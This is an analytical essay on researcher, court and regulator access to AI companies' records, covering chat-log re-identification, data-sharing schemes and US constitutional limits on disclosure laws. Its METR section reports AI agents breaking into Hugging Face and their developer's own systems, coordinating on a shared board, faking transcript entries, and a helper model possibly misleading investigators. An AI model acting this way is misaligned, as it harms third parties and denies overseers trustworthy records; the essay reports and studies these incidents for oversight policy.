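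These interviews contain unusually rich professional detail, and the researchers selected the 143 because they were vulnerable to re-identification. Wen and Li's check of all 1,250 real interviews, which verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, is a better guide to everyday risk. An ordinary chat about a recipe must be much safer. But even if the rate were a hundred times lower, a sample of 20 million chats would contain nearly 7,000 that someone could trace to their users.

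Rewriting the text is the most promising defence so far. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested it on 53 interviews already known to be traceable. After the interviews were anonymized with Presidio, attackers still identified 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model they used. The paper's own method uses a model to find risky passages and replace them with vaguer ones, which reduced the number identified to between 0 and 7. The rewritten interviews kept about three quarters of the information that researchers wanted. That might be good enough for a study of how people use AI, but not for a court deciding whether ChatGPT copied an article word for word, because the rewritten chats wouldn't preserve the original wording.

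### What OpenAI removed from the court's sample

OpenAI had to keep the original wording of the 20 million chats, so it masked items within them. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the procedure removes personal identifying information and other sensitive items such as passwords. The company's December brief lists names, contact information and numeric identifiers as the items removed. The procedure is not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone directly, such as medical details, finances, source code or trading strategies. Neither document gives an error rate for the procedure.

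OpenAI had reason to emphasize its tool's limits because it was trying to keep the chats from the publishers, but the research on masking suggests that it was right about them. How much risk remained is less clear, because other protections applied. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their consultants could see the chats, and Belanger reported that they could search the data but not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case.

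Random sampling also helped protect users' privacy, though the court did not list it among its safeguards. AOL had released months of searches for each person, whereas the publishers picked individual conversations, at random according to OpenAI, from a list the company had supplied. If OpenAI held 30 billion conversations, the sample included one in 1,500, so someone with 600 chats would have fewer than one in the sample on average. The publishers would seldom have had two chats from the same person to combine. This protection disappears if a court needs to follow particular users over time, as it might in a case about a chatbot's effect on a teenager's health.

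### What patients and users agreed to

A trial patient signs a consent form that an ethics board has reviewed. The form covers the trial's purpose and risks, who may see the records, and the patient's right to leave at any time. A chatbot user accepts terms of service that nobody reviews on the user's behalf and that typically allow the company to hand over data when the law requires it. In the New York case, the users whose chats OpenAI handed over had no opportunity to object.

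The *Times* did have a chance to object when OpenAI asked for the logs of the newspaper's internal AI tool. It argued that the logs would expose its reporters' work, and Judge Wang refused OpenAI's request. OpenAI complained in its brief that the court had protected the newspaper's private information but not that of people with no lawyer in the case. The comparison is imperfect, since reporters have a recognised legal privilege and most chatbot users don't. Still, some users must have been discussing equally confidential matters, and nobody checked for those conversations.

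Medical consent has gaps too. Forms for older trials often said nothing about sharing data with outside researchers, so companies rely on anonymisation instead. Even a clear form can mislead participants. The script for some of Anthropic's interviews included a promise that people's words "won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported her matches, Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

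Developers could ask users for specific permission to share their chats with approved researchers. That would work for general studies but not for litigation, because people who had used a chatbot to copy articles would be the most likely to refuse. Users' permission also wouldn't cover the spouses, children and patients they describe in their chats.

### Yale, Vivli and the company portals

Drug companies that won't publish patients' records often let approved researchers analyse them. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 with Medtronic, a maker of medical devices. Critics had accused the company of playing down the harms of a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery. Yale gave Medtronic's data to two independent teams, which reported in 2013 that the protein had no clear advantage over an ordinary bone graft. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave Yale the authority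 to decide who could use its trial data.

To request trial data through YODA, researchers submit a written proposal stating their research question, method of analysis and conflicts of interest. Yale checks that the purpose is scientific and that the trials can answer the question. The researchers then sign an agreement and work on a secure remote system, from which they can take results but not patients' records. The company that supplied the data can't veto their paper. GSK opened its own portal in 2013, and other companies soon joined it under an independent review panel. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, now offers data from thousands of trials run by many companies and universities through a similar process.

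Researchers were slow to use these schemes. By late 2015, the portal that GSK had started had received fewer than 200 proposals. Its panel had approved most of those it reviewed, and one had led to a published paper. Around the same time, researchers had requested data from only about 15 percent of the more than 3,000 trials available on that portal and two similar ones. The platforms now list well over a hundred papers between them. Most applicants have wanted to ask new questions, and few have tried to check a company's original conclusions, as the team that reanalysed Study 329 did. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how the schemes would handle a hostile request.

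### Researcher access in Europe and summaries of chats

Drug companies joined these schemes voluntarily, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act compels large online services to give researchers data. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. A researcher who wants internal data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to minors, applies to a national regulator. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that release would endanger security or trade secrets. A company that objects must propose an alternative.

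The detailed rules for researchers' requests for non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act took effect on 29 October 2025, so there is little evidence yet about how well they work. The act also gives researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the act's threshold of 45 million for very large search engines. The "search engine" category fits that feature better than the rest of the chatbot, so researchers might find it easier to get retrieval logs, which consist largely of public web pages, than private conversations.

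Developers prefer to publish summaries. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to describe each conversation in general terms and then groups similar descriptions. It discards any group with too few users or chats, and another model checks what remains for private details. The minimum group size follows the same reasoning as the EMA's minimum of eleven patients. OpenAI used a related approach to study a million ChatGPT messages. It de-identified the messages and, according to its brief, none of the researchers could read them.

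Summaries protect people well and are probably the best way to learn what millions of people use chatbots for. They are a poor way to find rare failures, because they omit any group of chats below a minimum size. Such a summary could easily leave out the 24 verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert found among 20 million chats. The company also chooses the questions and runs the analysis, so outsiders can't discover what it left out.

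### METR at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to read its raw records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreed scope excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis.

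OpenAI also selected the records. On the first visit the investigators got about 285 transcripts, which staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR criticised the gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site. To test the collection, the investigators then took 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. No AI disclosure law gives outsiders a way to run such a check.

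The team couldn't retrieve records directly or question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. Most transcripts were too long for the three people on the team to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made errors or deliberately misled the team. Agents had also faked some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

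METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it made some editing decisions to help keep other developers willing to invite investigators.

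| Scheme | Who chooses the question | Who approves access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA Project | The researcher | Yale | Nobody, if the paper protects patients |
| Vivli | The researcher | An independent panel, after the company's checks | Nobody, if the paper protects patients |
| Digital Services Act | The researcher | A national regulator | The law protects personal data and trade secrets |
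| METR at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI together | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Privacy doesn't explain why the last row is so much stricter, because the transcripts recorded software agents taking a test and should have contained little private information about users. METR still saw much more of an AI developer's records than any regulator is known to have seen, and OpenAI twice gave it more than the original agreement required.

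A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a law requiring companies to submit to outside investigation after serious incidents. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for inquiries into which training runs produced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

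Under a compulsory scheme, the investigators would choose the dates and retrieve the records, and a judge or agency would rule on any passage the company wanted to remove. The investigators could then have examined the week after 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into more of the company's own systems.

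## Constitutional and trade-secret limits in the United States

Any American law that forced AI developers to let in investigators or publish records would probably face a lawsuit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over California's training-data law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Such suits usually raise two objections. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a company can argue that a disclosure law unconstitutionally compels it to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a trade secret can be property. The speech objection is the greater threat to a disclosure law, because a court that accepts it normally blocks the law, while a company that proves a taking usually gets only money.

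### Three tests for forced speech

A judge first decides how closely to examine the law, and there are three main levels.

| Test | What the state must show | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The information is purely factual and uncontroversial, the rule is reasonably related to a substantial public interest, and the burden is not excessive | Facts that a seller must disclose about its product or service |
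| *Central Hudson* (1980), called intermediate scrutiny | The public interest is substantial, the rule directly advances it, and the rule goes no further than necessary | Limits on commercial speech; required commercial disclosures that don't qualify for *Zauderer* |
| Strict scrutiny | The public interest is compelling, and the rule is narrowly tailored to it | Required statements that are not commercial speech |

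Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under the test from his case, a legislature needs a sensible reason for its rule but little evidence. Under strict scrutiny, courts presume that the law is unconstitutional, and states rarely win.

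The choice of test therefore often decides the case, and it depends on whether the disclosure is commercial speech, which courts usually define as speech that does no more than propose a sale. An advertisement fits that definition, but a compulsory report fits it poorly because the company is selling nothing to the reader. Companies argue for this reason that reporting requirements should face strict scrutiny. States respond that requirements to file tax returns, report accidents and list side effects would then be presumptively unconstitutional too.

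### What Monsanto could expect

Pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data before they can sell a product. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto challenged a law that let the agency use Monsanto's data to judge rivals' applications and publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property where state law protects them. Whether disclosure would take that property depended on what confidentiality federal law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

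| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No, because the company knew the terms and applied anyway |

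A regulator can publish a company's data without paying for it if the law warned the company before it submitted the data. California and New York have exempted incident reports from public-records requests. If either state repealed its exemption, it could probably release new reports without paying compensation, but a developer might claim compensation for trade secrets in the old ones. A legislature that may want to publish reports later should say so in the original law.

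The Court also declined to block the pesticide law, since Monsanto could sue for payment afterwards.

It is less clear how far *Monsanto* applies beyond pesticides. The Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a valuable benefit that the government gave in return for the data. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to review a ruling on an Oregon law, the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, relies on two later decisions that limit this idea. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is an ordinary use of property, so the government could not make growers give up their rights in order to do it. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit their ingredient lists and allowed officials to publish them if that could reduce health risks. The court rejected the state's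 argument that the right to sell cigarettes there was a benefit like a pesticide registration.

Chatbots look more like cigarettes than pesticides in this respect. Developers can sell them in the United States without a license from any agency, and most have never given a regulator their training-data records. Requiring developers to submit a file before release, as drug companies do, would put them closer to Monsanto's position after 1978.

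### Oregon's drug prices

PhRMA wants to overturn *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling on a 2018 Oregon law by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The law applies when a manufacturer raises the price of a drug by 10 percent or more in a year and the drug costs at least $100 a month. The company must report its sales revenue, profit, the ten highest prices it charged abroad, and the factors behind the increase. A state agency then posts the report on its website but withholds trade secrets, unless it decides that the public interest requires their release.

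By May 2020, companies had used the trade-secret exemption to claim 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By the time of the ruling, the agency had published none of the information claimed as secret. California and New York let AI developers redact some of what they publish, and both states should expect similar numbers unless someone checks the claims.

A trial judge struck down Oregon's reporting requirement in 2024, and the appeals court reversed him in August 2025. It classed the reports as commercial speech because they give economic information about particular drugs on the market. The court upheld the law under *Central Hudson*, so it did not need to decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. Oregon had no evidence that publishing prices makes drugs cheaper, but the court did not require any, because the state's stated aim was to reduce the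 gap between what sellers and buyers know and to give buyers leverage in negotiations.

On trade secrets, the court weighed three factors and found that none helped PhRMA: the rule's economic effect, the company's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. According to PhRMA, the court reasoned that companies that choose to sell in a highly regulated market can't reasonably expect their secrets to stay safe. That would be a sweeping rule if a court applied it to every regulated industry. But PhRMA challenged the public-interest exception before Oregon had used it, so no court has yet considered the release of an actual secret.

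Judge Carlos Bea agreed about the trade secrets, but for the narrower reason that Oregon's law had long allowed disclosure in the public interest. He dissented on the speech claim. He argued that explaining why a price rose means giving an opinion on a politically contested subject, and that a person buying a Ford pickup would not expect the dealer to set out the company's internal pricing forecasts. He did not object to requiring companies to report the price, the sales revenue or the prices abroad. Even under his dissent, then, a state could demand plain figures about a product, which make up most of a training-data summary.

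In the case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, PhRMA's strongest argument to the Supreme Court is that every disclosure law reduces a gap in information, so a state that can rely on that aim alone will always win. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the same point as an appeals judge in 2014, in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, though he voted to uphold the labels, which had a long history. The Ninth Circuit agreed that consumers' curiosity alone is not enough. It thought Oregon also had an interest in fair bargaining over drugs, although the state offered little proof that its law improved that bargaining.

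In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its view of *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, which usually means the justices are taking a petition seriously. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the petition as pending. If the Court takes the case and rules for PhRMA, California will lose one of its main precedents for the AI law.

### xAI's case against California

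xAI brought three claims against AB 2013, the training-data law. It argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win in the end.

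On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law. As quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he thought that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than a likelihood. He applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter test than *Zauderer*, and the law passed. He chose *Central Hudson* partly because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising, according to the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

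The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company did not prove that it had any unique dataset, particular dataset size or special process that a summary would expose. The judge also noted that the company could sue for compensation later if the law took its property. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". Courts let parties file evidence under seal, so a company can offer proof of a secret without making it public. The ruling therefore leaves room for a better-documented claim, perhaps from a developer that has to name a dataset its rivals don't know about.

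xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a non-profit filed for itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups in support of California, sets out xAI's main arguments and answers them:

- xAI argues that a data summary does not propose a sale and that it has no commercial motive to publish one. The groups reply that the same is true of a drug maker that must disclose dangerous interactions.
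- xAI argues that Oregon's law concerned reports to an agency, whereas California makes the developer speak to the public itself. The groups reply that Oregon's agency published the reports too.
- xAI compares the law to one that made social media companies explain how they moderate hate speech and other contested content, which the Ninth Circuit found likely unconstitutional in 2024. The groups reply that those companies had to reveal opinions, while AB 2013 covers facts such as the number and type of data points.

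xAI's most useful point is that Oregon's law has companies report to the government, while California's has them address the public, a distinction the Oregon ruling discusses at length. But this would not win the case by itself, since the Ninth Circuit has also upheld rules that make businesses give facts directly to customers. California could also easily remove the difference by having developers file their summaries with a state agency, which would post them, as already happens with drug sponsors' results tables. In a 1988 case about charity fundraisers, the Supreme Court suggested that a state may publish financial forms itself even where it can't make the fundraisers recite the same facts to donors.

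The social media comparison is somewhat persuasive for two of AB 2013's twelve topics. A developer must explain how its datasets further the purpose of its system and why it cleaned them. The answers are unlikely to be controversial, but they are explanations rather than figures. If a court objected to these two topics, it could strike them and leave the other ten.

The groups also point out that xAI compared training data to ingredients when it argued about trade secrets at the February hearing. They think this supports their own comparison with food labels, but it also supports xAI a little, because the cigarette makers in Massachusetts were protecting lists of ingredients too. Much depends on how detailed the list is. A rival would learn almost nothing from a summary that mentions "public websites", but the exact proportions of each source might be very valuable.

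California's own brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between AI models. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

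### A line through California's climate laws

Nine days before that argument, the same court ruled on two other California disclosure laws, which the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged. According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue must still report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One would have made those companies report indirect emissions, such as those of their suppliers and customers, starting in 2027. The other would have made companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

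The court thus allowed figures that a company can work out from its own meters and energy bills. It blocked a figure that depends on other companies' activities and a climate-risk report that requires a forecast. Facts about training data belong with the permitted figures, because a developer has its own record of what it collected. A published assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk report. The court ruled only on what the business groups are likely to prove, so the final judgment could draw the distinction differently.

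The Ninth Circuit's ruling on the climate-risk law also weakens one of PhRMA's arguments. PhRMA warned the Supreme Court that under the Oregon ruling, governments' creativity would be the only limit on what they could demand, and it gave the climate-risk law as one example. The Ninth Circuit has now found that law likely unconstitutional, so it evidently does recognise a limit.

### Sealed records

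Companies have weaker constitutional objections when a court or regulator keeps the records private. A discovery order covers documents that already exist, so it doesn't make a company write a statement or adopt an opinion. It applies to the parties to the lawsuit, and a judge can narrow it. A protective order also answers most of the property objection. Under *Monsanto*, a trade secret loses its protection when its owner discloses it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, and lawyers who read documents under a protective order have that duty. When OpenAI fought the order to produce 20 million chats, it relied mainly on relevance, burden and users' privacy rather than the Constitution.

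Confidential filing has similar advantages. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a tax form on cash payments because the filer only had to give the government information, not spread a message he disagreed with. In 2011 another court applied a lenient test to an investment manager's reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court considered only disclosure to the agency and did not rule on publication.

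A disclosure requirement can still be unconstitutional when the filings are kept confidential. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online companies to assess, in confidential reports, how their services might harm children. The reports required companies to judge which content is harmful. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state confidentially, because it burdened the donors' freedom of association. California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of those forms online. A state that collects incident logs would need better security, since a leak could expose users and reveal weaknesses to attackers.

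### Four rules for model M

Suppose a state wants records about model M, the chatbot that answers teenagers' health questions. It could write any of these four rules.

| Rule | Speech objection | Property objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | Weak for facts | Weak for general descriptions, stronger for exact proportions | Probably survives |
| Report incidents to the state in confidence | Weak for listed events, stronger for forecasts | Weak while the reports stay secret | Probably survives |
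| Publish incident reports | Moderate, especially for models not on sale | Moderate, but redaction helps | Survives if it sticks to facts |
| Publish raw logs | Strong | Strong | Probably fails |

California's data-summary requirement has already passed *Central Hudson* once. A rule that also required the name and version of each dataset would still require facts, and it would serve a clearer purpose. But developers would have a stronger trade-secret claim against it, at least for datasets they assembled themselves. The state could reduce that risk by applying the rule only to models whose training starts after the law passes, so that developers know the terms in advance. AB 2013, by contrast, also covers older models.

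A requirement to file confidential incident reports is most likely to survive a constitutional challenge when the state lists the events that trigger a report, because whether an event happened is a question of fact. California's current rule on models that deceive their developers depends instead on a forecast of risk, which gives developers their best constitutional argument against the rule.

Public incident reports raise a further problem because the Oregon ruling concerned drugs that anyone could buy. If an incident happens while a company is testing a model it has never released, the report does not describe a product on the market, so a court might not class it as commercial speech. The climate ruling gives states some support, since the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations, which are not product information either. The FDA can also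 publish device makers' reports of injuries. A state would have a stronger case if it published the reports itself, limited them to what happened and what the company did about it, and removed details that would help an attacker.

A rule requiring developers to publish raw logs would be the hardest to defend. It would require no new statement from the developer, but the logs contain the words of users who never agreed to an audience, and some users would stop asking about their health if strangers could read the questions. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would also have to explain why it needed all the logs published when samples, summaries and access for approved researchers could answer most of its questions. The developer would also have a strong property claim, because the logs could include the raw reasoning that OpenAI largely kept out of METR's public report on grounds of intellectual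 property, and a rival could train its own model on that text. If a court upheld the rule but found a taking, the state would have to compensate the developer for the value of the published material.
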